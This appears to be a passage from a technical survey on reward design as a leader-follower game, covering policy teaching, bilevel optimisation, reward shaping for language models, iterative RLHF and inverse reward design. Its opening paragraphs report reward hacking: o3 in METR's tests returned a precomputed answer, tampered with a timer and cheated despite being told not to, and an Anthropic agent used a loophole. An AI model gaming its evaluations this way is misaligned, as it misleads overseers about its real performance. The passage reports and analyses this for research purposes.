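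Çağatan and Zhao found clearer evidence when they used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on the observed reward. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero. The untrained models had shown no such gap. The trained models found the back-and-forth trick so quickly that they never tried a full lap. In two of the other grid worlds, giving credit for individual steps instead of whole runs didn't help, and in one of them, prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help either. An IRD agent that learned by trial and error could have the same problem, because even a correct reward for laps has no effect on an agent that never completes one.

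In other cases, the model could identify what the user wanted but did something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

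In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. Such behaviour occurred in only 0.7 percent of runs across METR's broader set of software tasks, but o3 eventually cheated in every run of one research task. METR acknowledges that the model may have treated the tests as a game, and that the prompt about real consequences was somewhat contrived. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes another METR study in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole despite instructions not to cheat or use workarounds.

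METR contrasts this with the agent in CoastRunners, which did not know what a race was and so couldn't have known that it was cheating. IRD addresses that kind of ignorance, but it assumes that the agent will act on what it infers. Rob does so because his programmers feed the posterior into his planner. A language model trained on test scores has no such link between inference and action, so it can describe the user's intention correctly and still do whatever training rewarded. Better inference alone would therefore not have stopped o3.

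Developers could use the inferred intention as the reward in training, but the model would then be optimising a new proxy with its own gaps. METR similarly warns against training a model with a monitor that penalises the cheating it detects, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring function, which means updating the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

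## 2022 to 2024: computing rewards that steer a follower reliably

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer corrects a proxy after seeing what the agent does with it. A designer who can predict the agent's response could instead choose a suitable reward in advance. Zhang and Parkes posed this problem, the leader's problem, in 2008 as policy teaching. The methods described here assume that the leader can calculate its own payoff from any behaviour, which Alice can't do for terrain she hasn't thought of. They also assume that the follower takes the reward at face value.

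### One optimisation inside another

Wu and colleagues, who introduced reward design with the example of grading, write the problem on two levels. If x stands for the leader's additions to the follower's reward, the leader's task is to

maximise V₁(π) over x in X, where π maximises V₂(π; x).

V₁ is the leader's expected total payoff, V₂ is the follower's expected total reward including the additions, and X is the set of additions the leader may make. In this model, the leader can add rewards only in certain states, no addition can be negative, and the total added can't exceed a budget.

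Suppose the follower can take a north route worth 5 or a south route worth 3. The leader gets 1 if the follower goes south and 0 otherwise, and it can add x to the follower's reward for the south route. The follower will go south only if x is at least 2. In a larger problem, the leader can't check every policy. A follower with 36 states and four actions in each has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10²¹.

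The usual solution describes behaviour by an occupancy measure instead of a policy. The occupancy measure m(s, a) is the expected number of times the follower takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. To find either party's payoff, multiply each of these counts by the reward for that action in that state and add up. The counts also have to be consistent, because the follower can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

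Σ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) m(s′, a′).

The left-hand sum covers all actions in s, and the right-hand sum covers all states and actions that could lead to s. ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′. The payoff and these constraints are linear in m, so the follower's problem is a linear program.

Linear programs have conditions that identify a best solution without comparing it with all the others. Here, they give each state a value ν(s) and require, for every action, that

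ν(s) ≥ reward for the action + γ × expected value of the next state.

For each action, it must also be true that either the follower never takes it in that state or the two sides are equal. In the route example, ν must be at least 5 and at least 3 + x. If the follower goes south, ν must equal 3 + x, so x must be at least 2.

The leader can therefore replace the requirement that the follower behave optimally with these conditions and solve for x, m and ν together. Each either-or condition needs a yes-or-no variable and everything else is linear, so this is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve, though sometimes slowly. Wu and colleagues took this procedure from 2023 work by Haoxiang Ma and others.

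### How hard the problem is

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, prove that the leader's problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always solved it could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, such as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

In their proof, chance sends the follower to one of several places, each with a job that has some value to the leader. The follower does the job only if the leader's bonus makes up for the effort. Suppose three jobs take 3, 2 and 2 units of effort and are worth 5, 3 and 3 to the leader, who has a budget of 4. The job worth 5 offers the most value per unit of effort, but its bonus leaves too little for either of the others. The leader does better with the other two, which are worth 6 together. With many jobs, finding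 the best combination can take extremely long. The budget limits the total bonuses the leader promises, although the follower reaches only one place and so collects at most 2 in this example.

Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two kinds of problem. In one, the states form a tree, so each state can be reached directly from only one other, though chance may decide which branch the follower takes. The smallest bonuses that produce a given behaviour leave the follower exactly as well off as it was without them, so the bonus needed in one state doesn't depend on bonuses further along. The algorithm works backwards from the ends of the tree, calculating how well the leader can do from each state with each possible share of the budget, and rounds the shares to keep their number manageable. If the leader can exceed its budget by a small fraction, the algorithm finds a solution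 at least as good for the leader as the best one within the original budget.

The other kind has a fixed horizon and no chance events. The leader can induce a behaviour if and only if it gives the follower a payoff that is lower than what the follower would otherwise get by no more than the budget. In one example, the follower's favourite path gives it 8 and the leader 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. With a budget of 1 the leader can get 3.5, and with a budget of 2 it can get 5. The algorithm saves time by discarding any path that is worse for one party and no better for the other. It finds the exact optimum if all rewards are multiples of a fixed small unit. Otherwise it needs a slightly larger budget, and the leader's payoff may be slightly below the optimum.

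### Ties the leader can't afford to break

Adding 2 to the south route makes both routes worth 5. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor (the optimistic convention), so adding 2 is enough. A weak one assumes the follower breaks ties against the leader (the pessimistic convention), so the leader has to add more, such as 2.1. A leader with a budget of exactly 2 can only create a tie, so its best payoff is 1 under the optimistic convention and 0 under the pessimistic one.

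A weak equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the leader's own reward falls as it adds more to the follower's. Adding 2.1 is then better than adding 2.2, and 2.01 is better still, but at exactly 2 the pessimistic leader expects the follower to go north, so there is no best amount to add.

The traditional advice is to add a slightly larger bonus than necessary. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this works in problems without cycles if one of the tied policies is better for the leader than all the others. An arbitrarily small extra bonus then makes that policy the follower's only best response, but the leader must have some budget left for it.

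Wu and colleagues point out that the leader sometimes can't make the best response unique. If two paths south pass through the same rewarded cells, the follower is indifferent between them whatever reward the leader adds. This is harmless if the leader values both paths equally.

### Additions with room for error

Ties are one of three weaknesses that Wu and colleagues identify in the standard solution. The follower may also value the additions differently from what the leader intended. If it values an addition of 2.1 at only 1.9, it goes north. Finally, the follower may not reliably choose its best response. Suppose it goes south with probability

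1 / (1 + e^((2 − x)/τ)),

where a larger τ means a less rational follower. If τ is 0.1, the follower goes south 50 percent of the time when x is 2, 73 percent when x is 2.1, and practically always when x is 3.

Their solution addresses all three weaknesses. Each behaviour is a best response for a certain region of additions, and for going south this region is x ≥ 2. An addition of 2 lies on the edge of the region, and an addition of 3 lies inside it with a margin of 1. An "interior-point allocation" is a set of additions that could all change slightly, in any direction, while the behaviour remains a best response. The margin is the largest total change for which this holds.

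If the behaviour is also the best one for the leader, the leader receives its full payoff however the follower breaks ties. The same is true if the follower misjudges the additions by a total of less than the margin. With an imperfectly rational follower, the leader receives at least the fraction

1 − 2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of that payoff. Here |A| is the number of actions, and b is how much the follower would lose by switching to the best deterministic behaviour that isn't a best response. For a single choice between the two routes, with x at 3 and τ at 0.1, b is 1 and the bound is 0.86. The true figure is almost 1, so the bound is cautious. With x at 2.1, b is only 0.1, and the bound is negative and therefore useless.

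The proof that ties do no harm relies on Wu and colleagues' assumption that the leader earns its payoff by getting the follower into the states where the leader can add rewards. If two tied behaviours differed in value to the leader, the follower would visit those states more often under the more valuable one. Reducing every addition by the same tiny amount would then lower the follower's reward for that behaviour more than for the other, so it would no longer be a best response. The additions must therefore have been on the edge of the region.

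This argument fails for other payoffs. If two paths lead to the only cell where the leader can add a reward, but the leader cares which path the follower takes, no added reward will help. Wu and colleagues extend their guarantees to such leaders under a stricter condition that requires the follower's whole reward function to have room for error. They do not establish when a leader can satisfy this condition.

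For the simpler payoff, Theorem 14 shows that an optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the leader could achieve its best payoff, with ties going its way, without spending the whole budget. In the route example, a budget of 3 meets this condition but a budget of 2 does not. Theorem 15 shows that if any optimal allocation is safe against ties, an optimal interior-point allocation exists too. So with a budget of exactly 2, no allocation guarantees that the follower goes south.

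To find such an allocation, the leader first calculates its best possible payoff, then looks for the additions that achieve this payoff with the largest margin. It only needs to check what happens when each addition separately goes up or down by the margin. This gives another mixed-integer linear program.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on computer security problems where a defender places rewards on decoys to draw an attacker away from real targets. They used two grid worlds and a small model of a network, each with a budget of 4. The payoff is the defender's expected reward when the attacker reaches a decoy. "Near-tie" means that the attacker picks the behaviour worst for the defender among those within one ten-millionth of the attacker's own best. "Imperfect" means that the attacker has τ = 0.01.

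| | Best possible payoff | Standard solution, near-tie | Interior point, near-tie | Standard solution, imperfect | Interior point, imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Network | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The standard program can return any optimal solution, so the robustness of its solution depends on luck. On the larger grid, its solution was nearly as robust as the interior point. On the network, its solution used only 1.218 of the budget of 4 and could lose more than half the payoff, while the interior-point method used the whole budget. The model doesn't penalize the defender for using more of the budget. A leader penalized for its additions would have to weigh the margin against the penalty.

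The method can also do poorly when followers are very irrational. With τ at 0.1 on the larger grid, a defender who knew τ could get 0.194, but the interior-point solution got about 0.001. The search took 10 to 20 steps on a laptop, and each step took between a fraction of a second and almost six minutes.

### Followers that learn

These programs need a list of every state and a model of the follower's whole problem. If the reward function is a neural network and the follower is a learning agent, researchers instead use gradient methods, which adjust the reward in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the leader's payoff. In the route example, no such direction exists if the follower is perfectly rational, because the payoff is 0 for every x below 2 and 1 for every x above it. If the follower is imperfect, the payoff rises smoothly with x. Researchers who use gradient methods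 therefore often add some randomness to the follower's choices, although irrationality complicated the problem for Wu and colleagues.

To choose a direction, the leader has to know how the follower's best response changes with the reward. The household from the electricity example, whose satisfaction from y units is 12y − y², shows how to calculate this. At a price of p per unit, it chooses y so that

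12 − 2y − p = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to p gives −2(dy/dp) − 1 = 0, so raising the price by 1 lowers consumption by half a unit. The −2 is the second derivative of the household's payoff with respect to y, and the −1 is the mixed second derivative with respect to y and p.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to agents with many parameters. The leader then has to invert the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the agent's parameters. For a policy with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries. *PARL* assumes that the leader can obtain all these derivatives exactly, and that the follower's problem has a unique optimum and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out suboptimal points where learning could get stuck.

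Under these assumptions, the average squared slope of the leader's payoff falls in proportion to 1/T after T updates. The method therefore approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, but this may not be the best reward, as in the example from *Adaptive Incentive Design*.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' main application, the leader learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The agent produces these trajectories, so changing the reward also changes the data, which they argue earlier methods ignored. They tested their method on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, where a program that knew the true reward made the choices in place of people. It needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than earlier methods. Because the leader's objective is to predict choices rather than to produce good behaviour, a reward could in principle also do well by steering the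 agent towards trajectories whose comparisons are easy to predict.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives. They vary the reward and the follower's policy together, as though the leader controlled both, and subtract a penalty from the leader's payoff:

leader's payoff − k × (follower's best possible reward − follower's actual reward).

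The constant k has to be large enough. Suppose the leader in the route example adds its full budget of 1.9. The follower then gets 0.1 less from going south than from going north. If k is 5, the penalised payoff is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for going south and 0 for going north, so the method wrongly predicts that the follower goes south. Any k above 10 corrects this. In general, Shen and colleagues prove that a k proportional to 1/δ is enough to keep the follower's shortfall below δ. A larger k also requires smaller steps, so the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to k.

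The penalty method requires only first derivatives. If the reward is linear in features, the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights depends only on the difference between the discounted feature counts of the follower's best policy and those of its current one. But the leader must recompute an approximately best policy for the follower after every change to the reward, and the method is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes no longer help.

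In ten randomly generated games with 100 states, the penalty method earned the leader more than a method in which leader and follower each pursued their own payoff step by step. Shen and colleagues also used the penalty method to learn rewards for three Atari games from comparisons based on the true score. On one game it trained more stably than an established method and matched its final performance, and on the other two it did better. They also extended the approach to two competing followers. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a leader who offers separate payments to several followers, each solving its own problem independently.

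Later work has made gradient methods more efficient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the fact that a follower with some built-in randomness has a best response with a known formula. In the route example, the formula gives the probability p of going south, and the derivative of p with respect to the leader's x is p(1 − p)/τ. At x = 2 and τ = 0.1, the derivative is 2.5, so raising x to 2.1 should add about 0.25 to p. It actually adds 0.23. For longer tasks, the leader can estimate the corresponding derivatives from samples without computing a Hessian. Some error remains if the agent's neural network can't represent the best response exactly.

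If ε is the target for the average squared slope, the number of samples this method needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for a 2025 method by Mudit Gaur and others. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about 100 instead of 1,000.

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same rate by updating the reward, the policy and the estimates of future reward together, instead of solving the follower's problem again after each change to the reward. They also show that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can fail even for smooth policies that give every action some probability, because a follower can get stuck at a policy that isn't its best. To avoid relying on that condition, they penalise the follower for departing from a reference policy. If the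 penalty is strong enough, the follower has exactly one best response in a neighbourhood of that policy, and training stays there with high probability. The guarantee covers that local response, which may not be the follower's best overall.

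## 2026: choosing a reward model for a language model as the leader's move

A language model tuned with a KL penalty is a follower of this kind. Its developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. They then tune the language model to maximise

expected score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model.

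The KL weight λ, which many papers write as β, controls how strongly tuning preserves the starting model's habits, including its fluency. If tuning succeeds completely, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where r(y) is its score. The tuned model therefore resembles the imperfectly rational follower choosing between the north and south routes, except that it also favours the answers it gave before.

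In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked which scores a developer should give a language model, given how the model responds to them. The developer, who supplies the reward model, is the leader, and the language model is the follower. The leader has a learned model of how much the user values each answer, but may give the language model any other scores between 0 and a bound B. It aims to maximise the user's expected utility, which is the average value of the answers the tuned model gives.

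B limits the leader, as the budget does in policy teaching, but it is meant to keep the language model from changing so much that it produces poor text that still scores well. When scores are between 0 and B, the KL divergence can't exceed B/λ.

### Passing on more than the user feels

In Wang and colleagues' example, a language model responds to a political question with a left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and λ is 1. If the leader uses those values as the reward, the relative weights of the two answers are 0.9e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, so the model gives the neutral answer only 23 percent of the time.

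| Scores passed on (left-leaning, neutral) | Neutral answers | User's utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 0 and no upper limit | almost 100% | almost 2 | almost 2.30 |

The user's own values make a poor reward here because the penalty preserves a habit the user dislikes. A leader who knows how the follower will respond should therefore exaggerate those values in the reward, up to the limit B. *Inference Time Alignment* (2026) adds that rewards shouldn't always be exaggerated.

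With two answers, only the gap between the scores matters, and tripling the gap has the same effect as dividing λ by three, so the leader is undoing part of the penalty. Whether that is wise depends on why the developers imposed the penalty. If the user also cared about staying close to the starting model, with the same weight λ, passing on the true values would be best by definition, because the follower would then be maximising what the user wants. In the example, utility minus the penalty is 1.16 with the true values and 0.69 with the exaggerated ones. The case for exaggeration assumes that closeness to the starting model has no value to the user in itself and that B is enough to prevent the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

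### A threshold for each prompt

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, the leader must also decide which ones to promote. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward gives B to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the user's expected utility after the model has responded to that same reward.

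Raising an answer's score makes that answer more likely and all the others less likely, which raises the user's average utility if the answer is better than the current average and lowers it if the answer is worse. The leader should therefore keep raising the scores of better-than-average answers until those scores reach B, and keep lowering the other scores until they reach 0.

Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 70 percent of the time, a decent one 25 percent and an excellent one 5 percent. The user values these answers at 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Suppose also that λ = 1 and B = 2.

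| Scores passed on (bad, decent, excellent) | User's utility |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the user's values) | 0.81 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.75 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.89 |

The threshold is 0.89, so the decent answer gets the full score. Rewarding only the excellent answer is worse than using the user's values as the reward, because the starting model gives that answer so rarely. If the starting model gave the excellent answer 20 percent of the time and the bad one 55 percent, the threshold would rise to 1.41 and the decent answer would get a score of 0. The best reward depends on how often the starting model gives each answer as well as on the user's values.

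To find the threshold, the leader uses the function

F(m) = average of w × (value − m),

where the average is over answers from the starting model, and w is e^(B/λ) for answers worth at least m and 1 for the others. F falls steadily as m rises, and it equals zero at the right threshold. In the first version of the example, F is about 1.13 at m = 0.5 and −0.33 at m = 1, so the threshold lies between them. At the midpoint, 0.75, F is 0.40, so the threshold is above 0.75. Repeating this step, called bisection, quickly leads to 0.89. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues estimate F from a sample of answers, usually ten.

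They then soften the rule. With a sharp threshold, a tiny error in an answer's estimated value can switch its score from 0 to B, and the reward makes no distinction between answers on the same side. The softened score is

B / (1 + e^(−α(value − m))),

which rises smoothly from near 0 to near B. A larger α makes the rise steeper. If α is 0, every answer gets B/2 and the model doesn't change. As α grows, the reward approaches the sharp threshold. In the experiments, a very steep rise worked well when B was small but lowered the average reward when B was large.

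The theorem also assumes that the language model finishes learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. In the paper's experiments, a reward model with perfect rankings but small differences between scores improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, an inaccurate reward model could even work better than the reward that defined success. With longer training, the gains from the inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

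The best reward model also varied with the starting model. Like the short-sighted agent at the fork, a language model with limited training may do better with a reward that differs from the true one. A reward with a sharp threshold also separates answers, but it treats many unequal ones as ties.

### Testing the threshold

Wang and colleagues tested the softened rule without retraining any language model. They used two existing methods that change how a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. ARGS uses the reward model to score the unfinished answer with each likely next token added. Controlled decoding (CD) trains a separate network to predict the score of the finished answer.

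The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and SHP, which is based on Reddit posts. The comparisons included the unshaped reward and two simple ways of rescaling it. Min–max stretches the sampled scores to fill a fixed range, and mean–std subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table gives average scores on 1,000 test prompts.

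| Model, prompts and method | Starting model | Unshaped | Min–max | Mean–std | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
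| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The soft threshold scored highest every time, though often by a small margin. Wang and colleagues left out CD with Llama because it hardly improved on the starting model even with the unshaped reward. With ARGS on a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, the average was −6.31 with the soft threshold, up from −6.80 with the unshaped reward.

Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate pairs of answers to 300 prompts. Averaged across the settings, the soft threshold's answers won or tied in 66.8 percent of comparisons with answers from the unshaped reward, 69.6 percent with those from min–max and 66.7 percent with those from mean–std. These figures count ties as successes, which makes them look more impressive than they are. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 67 percent of the time. They do not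 report wins and ties separately.

The experiments also depart from the theorem in two ways. Wang and colleagues capped the weight w at 2 to keep the calculation stable. In the three-answer example, w should be 7.4, and the cap would lower the threshold from 0.89 to 0.54. They also limited B for each prompt according to the spread of the sampled scores. With ARGS, the shaped scores could cover no wider a range than the original ones, so the leader couldn't have exaggerated at all in the political example, where the user's values differ by 1. The gains with ARGS must therefore come from redistributing scores within the original range, so they support the practical method more than the argument for exaggeration.

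A separate test supports bounding the scores. When Wang and colleagues reduced the penalty for ARGS without limiting the scores, the average score rose, but the answers won or tied against the starting model's less than 40 percent of the time. Capping each token's score at 2 prevented this. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for these methods than for whole answers, because the limit on the KL divergence is multiplied by the number of tokens. For 128 tokens, with B at 15 and λ at 2, the limit is 960. By comparison, a model that switched completely to the neutral answer in the political example would have a divergence of only 2.3.

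### If the learned preferences are wrong

Wang and colleagues use one learned reward model both to represent the user's values and to score the results. A higher score therefore shows that the method does better by that reward model's standard, which may differ from what the user wants.

If the reward model is wrong, exaggerating its values increases the harm. Suppose it has the political example backwards, and the user actually values the left-leaning answer at 2 and the neutral one at 1. The starting model gives the user 1.90. Passing on the mistaken values lowers this to 1.77, and passing on the exaggerated values of 0 and 3 lowers it to 1.31. The penalty that the exaggeration was meant to offset would have limited the harm.

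Wang and colleagues checked two kinds of error. Adding random noise to the scores during decoding made almost no difference, but random noise doesn't consistently favour the wrong answers. They also used one reward model to guide the answers and another to score them. The soft threshold still did best, with an advantage over the unshaped reward that ranged from 0.06 to 0.31. The smallest gain came from a pair of reward models that disagreed on 40 percent of comparisons and picked the same best answer out of ten only 20 percent of the time. Two reward models can also share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't establish what people want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-meaning user and carefully chosen preference data.

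Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that preference data cover only a small part of what a language model could write, and that tuning favours whatever the reward model overrates outside that part.

### Who moves first?

Developers can correct some of these errors through iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which they collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. The language model's answers then determine what the reward model learns next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, therefore make the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. They call this the natural ordering and note that Jacob Makar-Limanov and others used it in 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, instead make the reward the leader's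 move.

In Wang and colleagues' game, the leader has to predict how a language model will answer once the reward is fixed, whereas in Gauthier and colleagues' game the language model leads, and the calculation has to predict how its answers will change the reward model. Ordinary training ignores this effect. If the reward model scores a certain kind of answer too highly, the language model produces more of it, and retraining the reward model on those answers reinforces the error instead of correcting it. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse". In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

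The proposed remedy adds a second term to the score, based on how training on an answer would change the reward model. In its simplest practical form, the term is the change in the answer's score at the latest retraining, multiplied by a constant. Suppose an answer's score has just fallen from 5 to 4. With a constant of 1, its adjusted score is 3, so the language model favors an answer whose score has stayed at 3.5. A falling score suggests that the reward model was overrating the answer and that the score may fall further.

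The leader also has a different aim in each paper. Wang and colleagues' leader maximises the user's utility, as far as the learned preferences represent it, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' leader maximises the score it will receive after retraining. Gauthier and colleagues' leader could therefore also gain from answers that train the reward model to overrate other answers. Their practical version removes this incentive by counting only an answer's effect on its own score, so the improvement doesn't come only from letting the language model lead.

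Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model judging answers in place of people. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, a version that used this judge to calculate the correction beat ordinary iterative training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version based on changes in score, which a developer could use in practice, won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. Wang and colleagues count ties as successes, which would give this version a success rate of 75 percent, but the method it beat would get 70 percent by the same count.

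Other games replace the reward model. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model leads and the follower picks the worst set of preferences within a distance ε of the estimated ones. The leader's regret grows at most in proportion to ε. This protects against modest errors in the preference data, whereas the leader in Wang and colleagues' game treats its estimate as exact.

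In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies. The follower sees the leader's actual answer before giving its own, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

Formenti and colleagues use the same order of moves to look for mistakes in reward models. They train several preference models on the same data. One language model writes an answer that should leave little room for disagreement, and another writes an alternative designed to make the preference models disagree about which is better. People can then judge the comparisons that cause the most disagreement. In small experiments with simulated preferences, the method found more comparisons that the preference models, on average, got clearly wrong, though it can't find mistakes that all of them share.

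## Inferring the leader's aim from the reward the leader chose

A developer who follows Wang and colleagues' advice might score a left-leaning answer 0 and a neutral one 3 on behalf of a user who values them at 1 and 2. Anyone who later took those scores for the user's values would think the user's preference was three times as strong as it is. To recover the real values, an observer has to work out which follower the leader had in mind, which other scores the leader could have sent, and how well the leader chooses. Inverse reward design (IRD) does this for Alice's proxy.

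### One decision, read forwards and backwards

In the reward design problem, Alice is the leader, and she commits to a proxy reward. The literal agent is the follower, and its payoff is that proxy reward. Alice's payoff is the true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* grades matches between models by strength. In a "definitional identity", the two models have the same parts under different names, so there is nothing to prove. In an "exact reduction", a theorem turns one model into the other and preserves its solutions and their values. In a "structural analogy", the models look alike, but their solutions can differ or agree only under extra assumptions. The monograph calls the match between reward design and a leader's problem exact, but by its own definitions the match is an identity, provided the agent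 fully optimises the proxy and both descriptions break ties in the same way.

*Inverse Reward Design* models the agent as a slightly unreliable robot. If the environment has no chance events, this robot still matches a Stackelberg follower, because its behaviour is an exact best response to a different payoff, the proxy reward plus the entropy of that behaviour. A tuned language model is an exact best responder in the same sense, with the KL penalty in place of the entropy.

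The monograph also describes reward design as mechanism design with a single agent. Mechanism design is the search for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. The participants usually have private information, such as how much an item is worth to them, and the rules are "incentive compatible" if telling the truth serves each participant best. The monograph equates reward hacking with a failure of incentive compatibility. This is only an analogy, because a literal agent has no private information to misreport. In Alice's case, the leader, not the follower, has private information.

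IRD assumes the leader chooses each proxy with probability proportional to exp(β × the leader's payoff), a rule economists call quantal response. Stackelberg models that allow for mistakes usually apply this rule to the follower, whereas IRD applies it to the leader. IRD then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over the leader's aims from the proxy the leader chose.

| Statement | Strength | Condition or reason |
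|---|---|---|
| Writing a proxy for a literal agent is a Stackelberg leader's problem | Identity | The agent optimises the proxy, and both models treat ties alike |
| IRD's designer is a leader who sometimes errs | Identity | The likelihood is quantal response over the leader's payoffs |
| IRD solves the leader's problem backwards | Exact, by Bayes' rule | The agent knows the training environment, the available proxies, the agent model and β, and has a prior |
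| Reward hacking is a failure of incentive compatibility | Analogy | A literal agent has no private information |
| An IRD agent is the follower in Alice's game | Analogy | It doesn't optimise the proxy, and it acts in a different environment |

No published work seems to combine the two problems directly. Papers on Stackelberg reward design calculate which reward a leader should send, and papers on inverse problems in Stackelberg games mostly infer what the follower wants. The calculation below appears in neither literature, but it needs only Wang and colleagues' political example and IRD's designer model.

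### What a perfect leader hides

In the political example, the starting model gives the left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time, λ is 1, and scores can range from 0 to 3. Suppose the neutral answer is worth g more to the user than the left-leaning one. By the threshold theorem, a perfect leader gives the full score to whichever answer is better than average and 0 to the other. The leader therefore gives the neutral answer 3 and the left-leaning answer 0, whether g is 0.1 or 100. An observer who sees these scores can tell that the user prefers the neutral answer, but not how strongly.

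With three answers, an observer learns less about how the user ranks them but something about their relative values. In the earlier three-answer example, the starting model gives a bad answer 70 percent of the time, a decent one 25 percent and an excellent one 5 percent. Scores can't exceed 2, and the best scores are 0 for the bad answer and 2 for each of the others. An observer can't tell from these scores whether the user prefers the decent answer or the excellent one.

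Suppose the observer already knows the order. Put the bad answer's value at 0, the excellent one's at 1 and the decent one's at d. A perfect leader promotes the decent answer only if d is above the average value that results:

d > (0.25e²d + 0.05e²) / (0.7 + 0.25e² + 0.05e²),

which means that d is greater than 0.35. For the starting model that gives the excellent answer 20 percent of the time and the bad one 55 percent, the leader sends 0, 0 and 2, which means that d is less than 0.73. An observer who sees both rewards can place d between 0.35 and 0.73. (The user's values were 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.5.) Different followers therefore reveal different trade-offs, as different training environments do in IRD. But no number of followers would reveal the overall scale, because doubling all the user's values leaves every optimal reward unchanged.

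### What a leader's mistakes reveal

Now let the leader in the political example make mistakes, with a β of 1, and suppose the only options are to send 1 and 2 or to send 0 and 3. The first option produces the neutral answer 23 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, so the second is better for the user by 0.46g. The leader sends it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.46g)).

| Preference gap g | Probability of sending 0 and 3 |
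|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | almost 1 |

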